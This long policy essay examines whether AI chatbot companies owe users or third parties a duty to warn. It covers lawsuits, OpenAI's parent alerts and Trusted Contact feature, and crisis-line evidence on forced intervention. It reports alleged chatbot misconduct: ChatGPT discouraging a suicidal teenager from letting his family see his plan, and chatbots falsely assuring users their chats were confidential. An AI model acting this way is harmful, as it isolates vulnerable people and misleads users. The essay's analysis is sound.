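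Some users treat a chatbot as a therapist. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatric journal, cites survey data suggesting that ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support in the United States. But a therapist meets each patient and agrees to treat them, while OpenAI has made no such agreement with its 800 million users, many of whom want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. The comparison with a therapist is most convincing for an app sold as therapy and weakest for a general assistant. One could argue that the relationship begins when staff review a user's account and decide whether to close it, but the police had also singled Poddar out and decided what to do with him.

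Plaintiffs may not need the premise if the chatbot helped the attacker. In *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that people already have to take reasonable care when their own actions might help someone else do harm. A company whose model gave an attacker advice on ammunition would be in a much worse position than one whose model had only received the attacker's messages.

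A court can ask what a competent psychologist would have concluded about Poddar, because psychologists have training, licences and shared standards. The people who review chats for an AI company have no comparable profession, so it is unclear what they should have foreseen. They also face a much lower base rate of dangerous people than therapists do. In a survey by Rosenhan and colleagues, 72% of therapists saw at least one potentially dangerous patient a year. The majority's view that needless warnings are acceptable is less persuasive when there could be thousands of them.

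Mosk's version suits AI companies better, because it applies only when someone has actually concluded that a person is dangerous. Lior proposes a similar narrow duty that begins once a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. A company could escape this duty by not reviewing anything, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. In one lawsuit Lior discusses, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself in 2025, alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it. If nobody at Google read those flags, the narrow duty would not have applied. A duty to review the most serious flags promptly would fix this, but more strangers would read more private conversations.

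Moore knew his patient's name and could try to have him committed. An AI provider may have only an email address and a rough location, and a user who threatens "my ex" hasn't told the provider who she is. The provider still has a duty, but a more limited one, because reasonable care never requires the impossible. When a paying customer names a target, the provider can do at least as much as Moore did.

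The company may need to do more than call the police, because Moore's call to them did not save Tarasoff. Californian therapists must also try to reach the victim, but the AI companies' published accounts mention only the police. A message from a technology company saying that one of its users plans to kill you could go to the wrong person of that name, or look like a hoax. The company would do better to ask the police to warn the target, and to contact her itself only if the police refuse and it can identify her reliably.

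### Should chats be as confidential as therapy?

In July 2025, Altman said that the law does not protect the confidentiality of conversations with ChatGPT and that he would like it to. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations* (2026) quotes a newspaper interview in which Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that therapists have an obligation to warn when they know someone will get hurt. If chats deserve the same confidentiality as therapy, the same exception for warnings should apply to them.

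Lior, by contrast, argues that AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a duty to report would conflict with fewer of the companies' other obligations. This seems right as a point of law, but Clark's objection was about people's willingness to talk, which depends on how confidential they believe the conversation is. According to the psychiatric editorial, characters on Character.AI and Meta's chatbots have told users that their chats were confidential, while the privacy policies allowed the companies to use those chats for training and marketing. A user who trusted such a promise loses as much from a report as a patient does.

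A patient whose therapist may have to report a threat can still expect her to keep everything else private. Lior's approach would also subject chatbot users to such reports, but without giving them that confidentiality. It would be fairer to introduce both duties together, so that a company that must report a serious threat against an identifiable person must also keep the rest of the conversation private. That would be narrower than the protection Altman wants if he means to keep chats out of court altogether.

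### Where a duty to report might stop

Volokh doubts that *Tarasoff* was right, though he accepts that most judges who have considered it disagree. He thinks a court could plausibly apply the duty to an AI psychotherapy app, and asks whether it would then extend to other products. A car might have to alert the police if its driver seems drunk, and Alexa or Google might have to report questions that sound like preparation for a crime. Each of these products contributes to the harm more directly than a therapist does, so ordinary negligence law could push manufacturers towards surveillance without any new statute. Volokh suggests that legislatures or courts may have to prevent this.

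Even a narrow duty could lead AI companies to monitor users more. If a company can be sued for missing a threat but hardly ever for reporting a harmless user, it has a strong incentive to monitor more closely and report more often, as Clark expected of therapists. One reply is that AI companies already scan conversations, so a narrow duty would only determine what they do with what they find. A car that does not monitor its driver, for example, would have nothing to report. This reply assumes that the duty would not change how much companies monitor. Lior similarly warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and let governments collect sensitive information, perhaps unconstitutionally.

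A statute could reduce the pressure by defining the threat that triggers the duty and stating exactly what a company must do to satisfy it. California did this for therapists nine years after the ruling. The statute would also need a penalty for careless reports, or companies would still find it safest to report everyone.

### Lawsuits in 2026

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal lawsuit against OpenAI over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that the case should give way to a similar one in state court. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the company had a duty to protect the mother. According to Courthouse News, the claims include "failure to warn", but in product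 law this usually means failing to tell people about a product's dangers, whereas *Tarasoff* is about warning a victim that a particular person is dangerous.

A lawsuit that a woman filed that month as Jane Doe comes closer. She alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but neither suspended his access nor warned anyone named in his chats. The company had once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If that is true, OpenAI had a flag and the names of possible victims. But the flag apparently concerned weapons, so a reviewer who saw it might not have known that the user was a danger to her.

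Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers filed in San Francisco, first claims negligent entrustment, the rule that applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. Under that claim, OpenAI would be at fault for letting him keep using ChatGPT, so she could win without any court deciding that AI companies have a therapist's duty to warn.

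## Suicidal users of ChatGPT: crisis advice, alerts to parents and the trusted contact

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, told ChatGPT over several months that he was thinking about suicide. His parents say they learned of these conversations only when they searched his devices after he died on 11 April 2025. He did not threaten anyone else, so neither California's duty to protect nor OpenAI's rule on calling the police would have applied.

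### What ChatGPT did with what he told it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Most public information about the conversations comes from their *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for them. OpenAI disputes their account. The complaint alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, was confiding in it by late autumn, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline".

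OpenAI's moderation software scores each message for signs of harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. A photograph he sent on the night he died scored 0%, although it should have been the most alarming item. His parents allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or passed them to a human reviewer, but did neither. If so, OpenAI had the information but nobody there knew about it, as Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges of Google.

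ChatGPT's replies allegedly made it less likely that Adam's family would find out. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the complaint is accurate, no reply would have been better than this one, because Adam had just thought of a way to let his family know.

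OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he got past warnings by claiming to be writing about a character.

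Both accounts could be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still, between those messages, talk a boy out of letting his family see how he feels. The parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam's own, but that total includes both helpline messages and the worst replies. OpenAI's figure is no better as a measure of encouragement, since it counts attempts to direct him to help, whether or not they brought him closer to telling someone. The full transcripts might settle the matter, but OpenAI filed them under seal. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) explains that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling.

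The two sides also disagree about whether ChatGPT alone knew of the risk. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI's answer to the complaint, in which the company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. The only evidence for this is what Adam typed, and his parents say they did not know. But even if it is true, it was a reason for ChatGPT to try harder. A boy who says that nobody noticed his calls for help wants someone to know, and an assistant could have helped him say it more plainly.

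The parents blame OpenAI's instructions to the model. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to make users feel "heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. They see this as a way to keep users engaged. There is also a good reason for such an instruction, because someone who mentions suicide for the first time and gets a flat refusal may not mention it again. But on the parents' account, the instruction included no push to involve another person.

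On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-question tests, but only 73.5% of the time in tests that continued over several exchanges. People who confide in a chatbot for months have long conversations, so the safeguards were weakest for the users most likely to have told nobody else. The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026 partly address this by carrying warning signs from one chat to the next.

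No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI was responsible. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against the company and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' case. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

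Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. The harms they list include failing to discourage suicide. This legal theory differs from the Raines' wrongful-death claim and could make a company liable for safeguards that work less well than it advertised.

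### Advice in the chat, and no call to the police

The most widely available safeguard is advice. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages users to contact a professional or someone they love, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse requests for self-harm instructions. None of this requires knowing who the user is, and a mistake does little harm.

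A panel with a phone number leaves the user to do everything else. It is easy to close, and showing it once hardly counts as encouragement. It would be better for ChatGPT to ask who is nearby and help the user write the first message to that person. Most of the evidence on what persuades suicidal people to seek help comes from crisis lines.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. That still appears to be its practice for adults. Its April 2026 safety notice mentions the police only in connection with harm to others, although it does not repeat the earlier statement. But Altman wrote in September 2025 that if the company could not reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, it would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm.

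An adult who tells ChatGPT that she plans to die tonight will therefore get crisis advice, but OpenAI probably won't tell anyone unless she has already named a trusted contact.

### Alerts to a parent or a chosen contact

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in autumn 2025, some months after Adam Raine died. It announced a version for adults on 7 May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*.

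| Step | Alert to a parent | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | A parent and a teenager link their accounts | An adult user names one other adult, who must accept within a week |
| What triggers it | Possible signs of acute distress | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Who reviews it | Trained staff | A small, specially trained team that aims to finish within an hour |
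| What OpenAI sends | Only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety | A brief notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way, a request to check in, and a link to advice on how to talk about it |
| What OpenAI withholds | The conversations | Chat details and transcripts |
| Whether the user is told | OpenAI does not say | Yes, before staff review the case |

An alert to his parents might have made a large difference for Adam. If the complaint is right about the flags, there were about four months when an alert could have reached them. They lived in the same house and could have checked things that no reviewer could see. But OpenAI would still have needed a reviewer to read the flagged messages, and the family would have had to link their accounts beforehand, which parents have little reason to do if they think their son uses ChatGPT for geometry.

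A teenager who knows about the alerts can also avoid them by using another account or another company's chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured how many do this, or how many tell ChatGPT less. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it tells the teenager about an alert. If it doesn't, a boy who learns from his mother that ChatGPT contacted her may never confide in it again. A warning would give him the chance to speak to her first.

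The Trusted Contact feature gives adults this warning. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact, encourages her to get in touch with that person herself, and suggests how to begin. Only then do staff decide whether to send the notice, so the user can make it less of a shock by calling first. The woman in Florida apparently had no such opportunity before Anthropic went to the sheriff.

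The warning also gives a user the chance to back out, because she can remove her contact in the settings at any time. OpenAI does not say whether removing the contact cancels a notice that staff are already reviewing. If it does, a person in crisis can undo in seconds what she arranged when she was well, but otherwise OpenAI may contact someone after she has withdrawn her consent.

Withholding the transcript does less harm here than in San Francisco, where the police had to judge a threat they could not read, because a friend can phone the user and ask. But a notice that self-harm "came up" leaves the friend unsure whether the user made a passing remark or had a plan for that night. A frightened friend who lives far away may well call the police, so a feature that OpenAI designed as an alternative to a police visit will sometimes lead to one.

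Every notice goes through human review, which should prevent many needless alarms but also means that a stranger reads some of the most private things a person has written. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Someone who signs up for Trusted Contact has agreed that a friend may receive a short notice, but may not have considered that a reviewer would read what she wrote.

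The team can review only so many cases within the promised hour. If 2% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week had an active contact, the team would have 24,000 cases a week. At ten minutes per case, that is enough work for 100 full-time reviewers, before allowing for nights and weekends. OpenAI calls the team small, so either very few of these users have enrolled or the trigger is much stricter than explicit signs of planning. An hour may also be too long for someone who is about to act.

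### How users find out about Trusted Contact

In September 2026, NPR tested whether ChatGPT tells users about its Trusted Contact feature. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account on her phone. The app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the voice assistant suggested she might be thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it.

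A test with one new account is not enough to establish what happens to most users. Trusted Contact also did not yet work in voice conversations, which may explain the wrong answer. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was working on voice support. She said that when a user is typing and seems suicidal, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact.

A crisis is a poor time to start setting up a trusted contact, because the contact has up to a week to accept the invitation and the feature does nothing until they do. A suicidal user who follows the suggestion may get no immediate protection from the feature, although the invitation itself might prompt a friend to call. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

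Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups her organisation had held, people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts asked for something like this, which they could arrange while thinking clearly.

These people already attended peer support groups, so they knew what it was like to tell someone. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and Lockman was unsure that a bot could overcome that belief. A trained clinician helps a patient decide whom to name, which the settings page does not do. Lockman still considered the feature another chance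 to connect people with human support.

OpenAI told NPR that there had been "good adoption" but gave no number. It does not appear to have published how many notices it has sent, how many contacts responded, or what happened to the users. Without these figures, the case for Trusted Contact rests on expert opinion and on general evidence that social connection protects people from suicide. OpenAI could publish the numbers of notices and responses without revealing anything about an individual.

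### Other companies

Anthropic does not allow users under 18 on Claude, so it officially has no minors whose parents it could alert. It said in December 2025 that a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and triggers a panel with crisis resources. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. By then, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after becoming attached to one of its characters, had told Congress about his death. Meta said in February 2026 that it was building alerts for parents whose teenagers try to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI.

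Excluding minors prevents a chatbot from harming them, if they do not lie about their age. But it also removes the chance that a child who would tell a chatbot first will get help as a result. Banning a violent user has a similar drawback.

Of the six companies whose policies Cheon and colleagues compared, only OpenAI limits police reports to cases of danger to others. Suicidal users of Claude or Google's Gemini therefore have less assurance than ChatGPT users that the company won't contact the police if they disclose suicidal thoughts, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic or Google does so.

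### What state laws require

Nearly a dozen American states now require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to help such as the 988 crisis line, according to Hanson. State attorneys general generally enforce these laws, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let private individuals sue.

None of the laws appears to require a company to tell a third person that a user may be suicidal. A company can meet the requirement to refer a user to crisis services by giving the user a crisis line's number, without identifying the user to the crisis line. The laws also don't set a point at which a chatbot must end a conversation. In effect, they require crisis advice, the first of OpenAI's safeguards, and let companies decide whether to send alerts.

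Most of them also require companies to publish aggregate figures on these referrals or send them to the state. Such figures can reveal a company that makes no referrals, but they are little evidence of whether anyone got help. If a state counted every time a chatbot recommended a crisis line, Adam Raine's conversations would have added more than 100 to the total, according to OpenAI's figures.

Detection conflicts with some privacy laws too. Oregon's law covers a user's "intent" to self-harm, which software has to infer from hints. Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts what companies may do with health information, including inferences about a person's mental state. Vermont requires consent that people can withdraw. Hanson warns that if people who use AI for mental health support refuse consent, developers may lack data from the users it is most important to detect. If a state required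 companies to alert third parties, the conflict would be sharper, because companies would have to disclose their inferences as well as make them.

### Consent given in advance

Asking users in advance whom to alert avoids much of what makes escalation objectionable. A user who names her sister has decided who will hear about a crisis, and she knows roughly what the message will contain. Users who haven't named anyone need not fear that their messages will be passed on. By the test of trust, this is the best practice that AI companies have adopted. It should deter very few people from confiding, since anyone who dislikes it can leave it switched off.

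Trusted Contact also lets the user withdraw whenever she likes, even when a crisis may distort her judgement. This makes it weaker than what psychiatrists call a *Ulysses contract*, in which a patient, while well, authorises others to act later even if she then objects. The weaker arrangement seems right for an ordinary consumer product, where nobody assesses whether the user understood what she agreed to, but it may fail people whose wishes change most in a crisis.

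The trusted contact feature's main weakness is that it does nothing for people who never enrol. Suppose, using invented figures, that encouragement alone gets 20% of 1,000 suicidal users to someone who can help, and that an alert would raise this to 40%. If 2% of the users have named a contact, the feature helps four more people. If 30% have, it helps 60 more. On these assumptions, OpenAI might do more good by asking every new user to name a contact or decline than by improving the wording of the notice. Users would be as free to refuse as they are now. The gain would be smaller if those who still declined were the ones who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts, as Lockman's doubts suggest they might be.

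Consent also protects users only if they choose the contact freely. A controlling husband may insist that his wife name him, and then learn of her despair before anyone who could help her does. Teenagers with linked accounts have less choice than an adult who is free to name someone else, because they cannot choose a different parent, and for some of them the parent is the reason for the distress. OpenAI says only that parents "may" be notified, which lets reviewers withhold an alert, but it does not describe what reviewers should do when the conversation suggests that the teenager is in danger at home. Reviewers should be able to alert someone else, such as a relative or a school counsellor whom the family agreed on when it linked the accounts.

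Some users have nobody to name as a trusted contact. OpenAI could let them choose a crisis line instead and agree in advance that a counsellor may call them. If a crisis line were willing to make the calls, the most isolated users would have the same protection as those with a close friend.

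## Crisis lines: persuading callers before sending help without consent

People with no friend to name as a trusted contact can still call or text a crisis line. The counsellor knows only what the caller tells her, and may be the only other person who knows of the danger. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had not told others about them. Crisis lines have argued for decades about when to send help to a caller who has refused it, and some have counted how often they do so.

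### Three answers to the same caller

Suppose a man calls a crisis line and tells the counsellor that he has pills in front of him, plans to take them tonight and doesn't want anyone to come. Her response depends on which line he called.

Americans who dial 988 reach a national network of more than 200 local centres. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If a caller is at imminent risk, the counsellor must first try to involve him in keeping himself safe, and then choose the least invasive measure that would work, such as having a neighbour take away his pills. Sending emergency services without his agreement is a last resort, which the policy requires if he remains unwilling or unable to protect himself or has already begun an attempt. 988 Lifeline (2024) sets a similar limit for callers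 who may hurt someone else.

Samaritans, the British charity, keeps most conversations confidential. It may tell someone if the caller is a child, or an adult who cannot make decisions about their own safety, perhaps because they do not understand the risk or have passed out during the call. A lucid and determined adult would probably keep the right to refuse help.

The strictest rule is in Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* On this American line, trans operators support trans callers and contact the authorities only if the caller asks them to, there is a credible threat to another person, or child-abuse law requires it.

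| Situation | 988 | Samaritans | Trans Lifeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult means to die tonight and refuses help | Sends emergency services as a last resort | Keeps the confidence if he can decide for himself | Sends nobody |
| An adult passes out during an attempt | Sends emergency services | May send an ambulance | Sends nobody unless the caller had asked |
| Someone else is in danger | Contacts emergency services if the harm is imminent | May contact other services about a person suffering abuse or harm | May contact the authorities about a credible threat |

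The 988 rule depends on how great the danger is, while the Samaritans rule depends on whether the caller can still make decisions. An AI company would find the Samaritans rule harder to copy, because a reviewer may find a suicide plan and a time in a chat but can learn little from typed messages about whether the user is drunk, psychotic or calmly resolved.

Samaritans callers can also withhold their identity. The charity can send help only if it knows who the caller is, and it tells callers that they choose what to reveal. Many AI users lack this control because the company already holds identifying information about them. Someone with a paid ChatGPT account, for example, gave OpenAI her payment details long before the crisis.

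### How often emergency services come

Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed records for Vibrant Emotional Health, the organisation that runs the 988 crisis line. The largest set covers nearly two million calls to local centres between late 2019 and 2023. Centres sent emergency services in 2.0% of them. About 0.8% of all calls led to a dispatch without the caller's consent, and about as many led to one with consent. In the other 14% of dispatches, responders could not find the person. An AI company with only an internet address would presumably fail to find people more often.

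The risk of an unwanted visit is much higher for callers in the most danger. About a quarter of the callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk agreed to emergency services, and another quarter got them without agreeing. These shares are approximate, because centres recorded dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately and many centres stopped reporting. If callers hear that forced visits happen less than 1% of the time, that figure is right for callers in general but far too low for those who are close to killing themselves.

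Many people fear a worse response than the average caller gets. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that 988 would send the police if they used it, and 40% worried that they would have to go to the hospital.

The outcome can also depend on who answers. In 2007, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% at one centre to 8.5% at another. Some of that gap may reflect different callers, but counsellors also apply different standards. Helpline staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* had no agreed definition of "imminent" risk. 988 dropped the term "active rescue" for unrequested help when it rewrote its policy in 2022. But Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that little had changed in practice.

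### What counsellors can persuade callers to do

The most detailed study of persuasion comes from the line that became 988. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers 491 calls from 2012. The 132 counsellors, at eight centres, filled in a form after every call from someone they believed to be at imminent risk.

On 76% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step. In 44%, callers acted at once to reduce the risk, for example by working out a safety plan with the counsellor. In 29%, they accepted a follow-up call, and in 13%, they agreed to get rid of whatever they had planned to use. About a quarter agreed to involve another person who could help keep them safe. This is the closest thing to a measured success rate for encouragement in such cases, because the counsellor would then no longer be the only one who knew of the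 danger.

In 39% of the calls, the counsellor judged by the end that the risk had fallen enough to make emergency services unnecessary. Even among the 99 callers who had already begun an attempt, 30% agreed to emergency services and 10% became safe enough without them. Counsellors sent help to nearly half of the 99 without their agreement.

Counsellors sent help without consent in 18% of calls where the caller engaged well, compared with 54% where the caller did not. Engagement may explain part of the difference, but the most desperate callers may also be the hardest to engage. Volunteers sent help without consent in 43% of their calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Volunteers may have handled harder calls, but skill and practice probably made some difference.

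These results somewhat overstate the counsellors' success, because the counsellors graded their own calls and nobody checked what the callers did next. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a less encouraging study by Mishara, in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of helpline users, stayed the same in 76% and seemed to get worse in 8%. But when Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed 654 callers afterwards for *National suicide prevention lifeline*, they found that about half of those referred to mental health care had used such care.

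### A trial of automated encouragement

A program can do some of this persuading, according to a randomised trial on Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short automated exchange would get more users in crisis to contact a crisis service (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). The exchange used buttons and prepared messages, not a language model.

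Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups when they joined in August and September 2017. Software later flagged posts by 1,580 of them as signs of a crisis, with help from human moderators in uncertain cases. The trial compared these 1,580 users. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then carried on using the app, while the 775 in the treatment group first had to say how likely they were to try the services.

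Only 22% answered "very likely", and the app let them continue. It asked the others what was putting them off. They could pick several reasons:

- 53% just wanted to chat.
- 43% did not want anyone to call the police.
- 31% felt their thoughts were too intense.
- 20% did not trust professionals.
- 14% had no phone.

Tapping a reason brought up two or three sentences that took the worry seriously and corrected any misunderstanding behind it.

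A few hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 49% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group said they had. That is a relative increase of 23%, or one more person trying a service for every 11 who got the exchange. But only 41% of people replied. If none of the others tried a service, the shares would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23.

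The result is encouraging for such a simple exchange, but there are reasons for caution. Users reported their own behaviour and may have wanted to please, those at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, and Morris co-founded Koko. The trial also cannot show whether anyone was safer afterwards, or which part of the exchange worked. Simply asking people how likely they were to seek help may have prompted some to do it. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a chatbot built on a language model can persuade people to seek human help, though such a chatbot could respond to a user's own reason for not seeking help instead of offering a menu.

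If the smaller effect held for the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, about 50,000 more people a week would contact a crisis service. 988 has handled an average of about 120,000 contacts a week since it opened, based on the total in KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Only some of the extra demand would fall on 988, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world. But an increase this large could still leave callers waiting unless somebody paid for more counsellors.

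The chatbot also gave an incomplete answer to users who feared the police, telling them that forced visits happened in less than 1% of cases. That agrees with the later 988 figures for all calls, but for callers at imminent risk the figure is about one in four. An assistant should give an American user both numbers and explain what triggers a dispatch. Some users will then decide not to call, which is a real drawback. But a user who trusts the lower figure and then finds officers at her door is unlikely to confide in the line or the assistant again. If a user hears both numbers and doesn't want to risk a visit, the assistant can suggest a line with a different dispatch rule or help her tell a friend.

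### What forced help costs, and whom it saves

Vibrant Emotional Health's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of* (2022) acknowledges the harm that involuntary hospital stays can do and calls the value of a police response for suicide prevention questionable. Trans Lifeline warns that police may injure or kill someone in crisis, and that an ambulance bill can make a poor caller lose her home. It adds that a visit can reveal to a teenager's parents that she is trans, and that a record of forced admission can make it harder to get gender-affirming surgery later. Several of these consequences could make a caller more suicidal than she was before she called.

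Trans Lifeline's own survey is weaker evidence. In 2015 the organization asked roughly 800 trans people about crisis lines. About 70% had never called one, and over half of these said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. A quarter of respondents reported contact with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. That is hard to reconcile with the 70% who had never called, unless other people made many of those calls or the quarter refers only to people who had used a line. Trans Lifeline does not explain how it found the respondents, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Its claim that forced intervention is "very common" conflicts with the 988 figures for callers as a whole, though not for those at imminent risk.

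The main argument for keeping forced help, and the one Vibrant relies on, is that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying. A caller who refuses an ambulance may later be glad it came. In the imminent-risk calls studied by Gould and colleagues, counsellors saw clear ambivalence in only a third of callers, and little or none in 45%. But all of these people had rung a suicide line or stayed on one, which suggests that part of them wanted someone to intervene.

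Some people are almost certainly alive because a counsellor overruled them. In the same study, counsellors sent help without the caller's agreement on 47 calls where an attempt was under way. A person who has taken an overdose may pass out before she can change her mind. Nobody knows how many of those callers would have died without the help. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reviewed the evidence and found no study showing that crisis lines lower suicide rates.

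Newer figures suggest that 988 may reduce suicides. From July 2022 to December 2024, 35,529 American adolescents and young adults died by suicide, 11% fewer than expected, according to *988 lifeline linked to 11 percent drop in youth suicide deaths*. The expected number is an estimate, and other changes after 2022 could account for some of the gap. The figures also reflect everything the line does, so they don't separate the effect of persuasion from that of forced visits.

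On this evidence, sending help without consent is easiest to defend once an attempt has begun, because the danger is clear and time is short. It is much harder to defend when a caller has only described a plan, since many such callers can be persuaded to take a safer step and an unwanted visit may itself do harm.

### Who hides suicidal thoughts, and why

People already hide suicidal thoughts from professionals who could act on them. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,510 American adults online in two samples, one of all ages and one of people aged 50 and over. Among those who had ever had suicidal thoughts, 38% of the first sample and 37% of the second had at some point kept them from a clinician. Among those who had experienced abuse, 42% of each sample had kept it from a clinician.

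Embarrassment was the most common reason for hiding any of the threats in the survey, at just over 70% in both samples. Other reasons, each given between half and two-thirds of the time, were fear of judgement, reluctance to take a hard next step such as treatment, and not wanting the information in their medical records. Neither sample represents the whole country, but the figures are more believable because two very different groups gave similar answers. Given this range of reasons, a promise never to call anyone would remove only some of what keeps people silent.

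For therapy patients, fear of hospital seems to matter more. Blanchard and Farber, in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, found that nearly half of the patients who hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. Many may have overestimated the consequences of speaking up. The study recommends telling patients clearly what does and does not lead to hospital. Publishing a threshold would give AI users similar information.

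If the two findings could be combined, roughly one in six people with suicidal thoughts would be hiding them from clinicians because they worry about being hospitalized. The estimate is crude because the findings come from different samples, and it concerns clinicians, who can have a patient admitted, while a chatbot cannot. In the break-even calculation for reporting policies, losing that many disclosures would make a badly targeted policy harmful, but a well-targeted one could still be worthwhile.

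In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2019), Julie Richards and colleagues sought to interview patients of a health system in Washington state who had denied thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire and attempted suicide within 60 days. Of 42 eligible patients, 26 agreed, according to Psychiatric News (2018). Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who later tried out Trusted Contact, conducted the interviews. Some patients said they had no such thoughts when they filled out the questionnaire, and NEJM Journal Watch noted that some attempts followed drinking or drug use. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2019) reported that others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, overreaction and a loss of autonomy. Twenty-six interviews cannot establish how common each reason is, but they show that fear of being overruled can keep people in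 real danger from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

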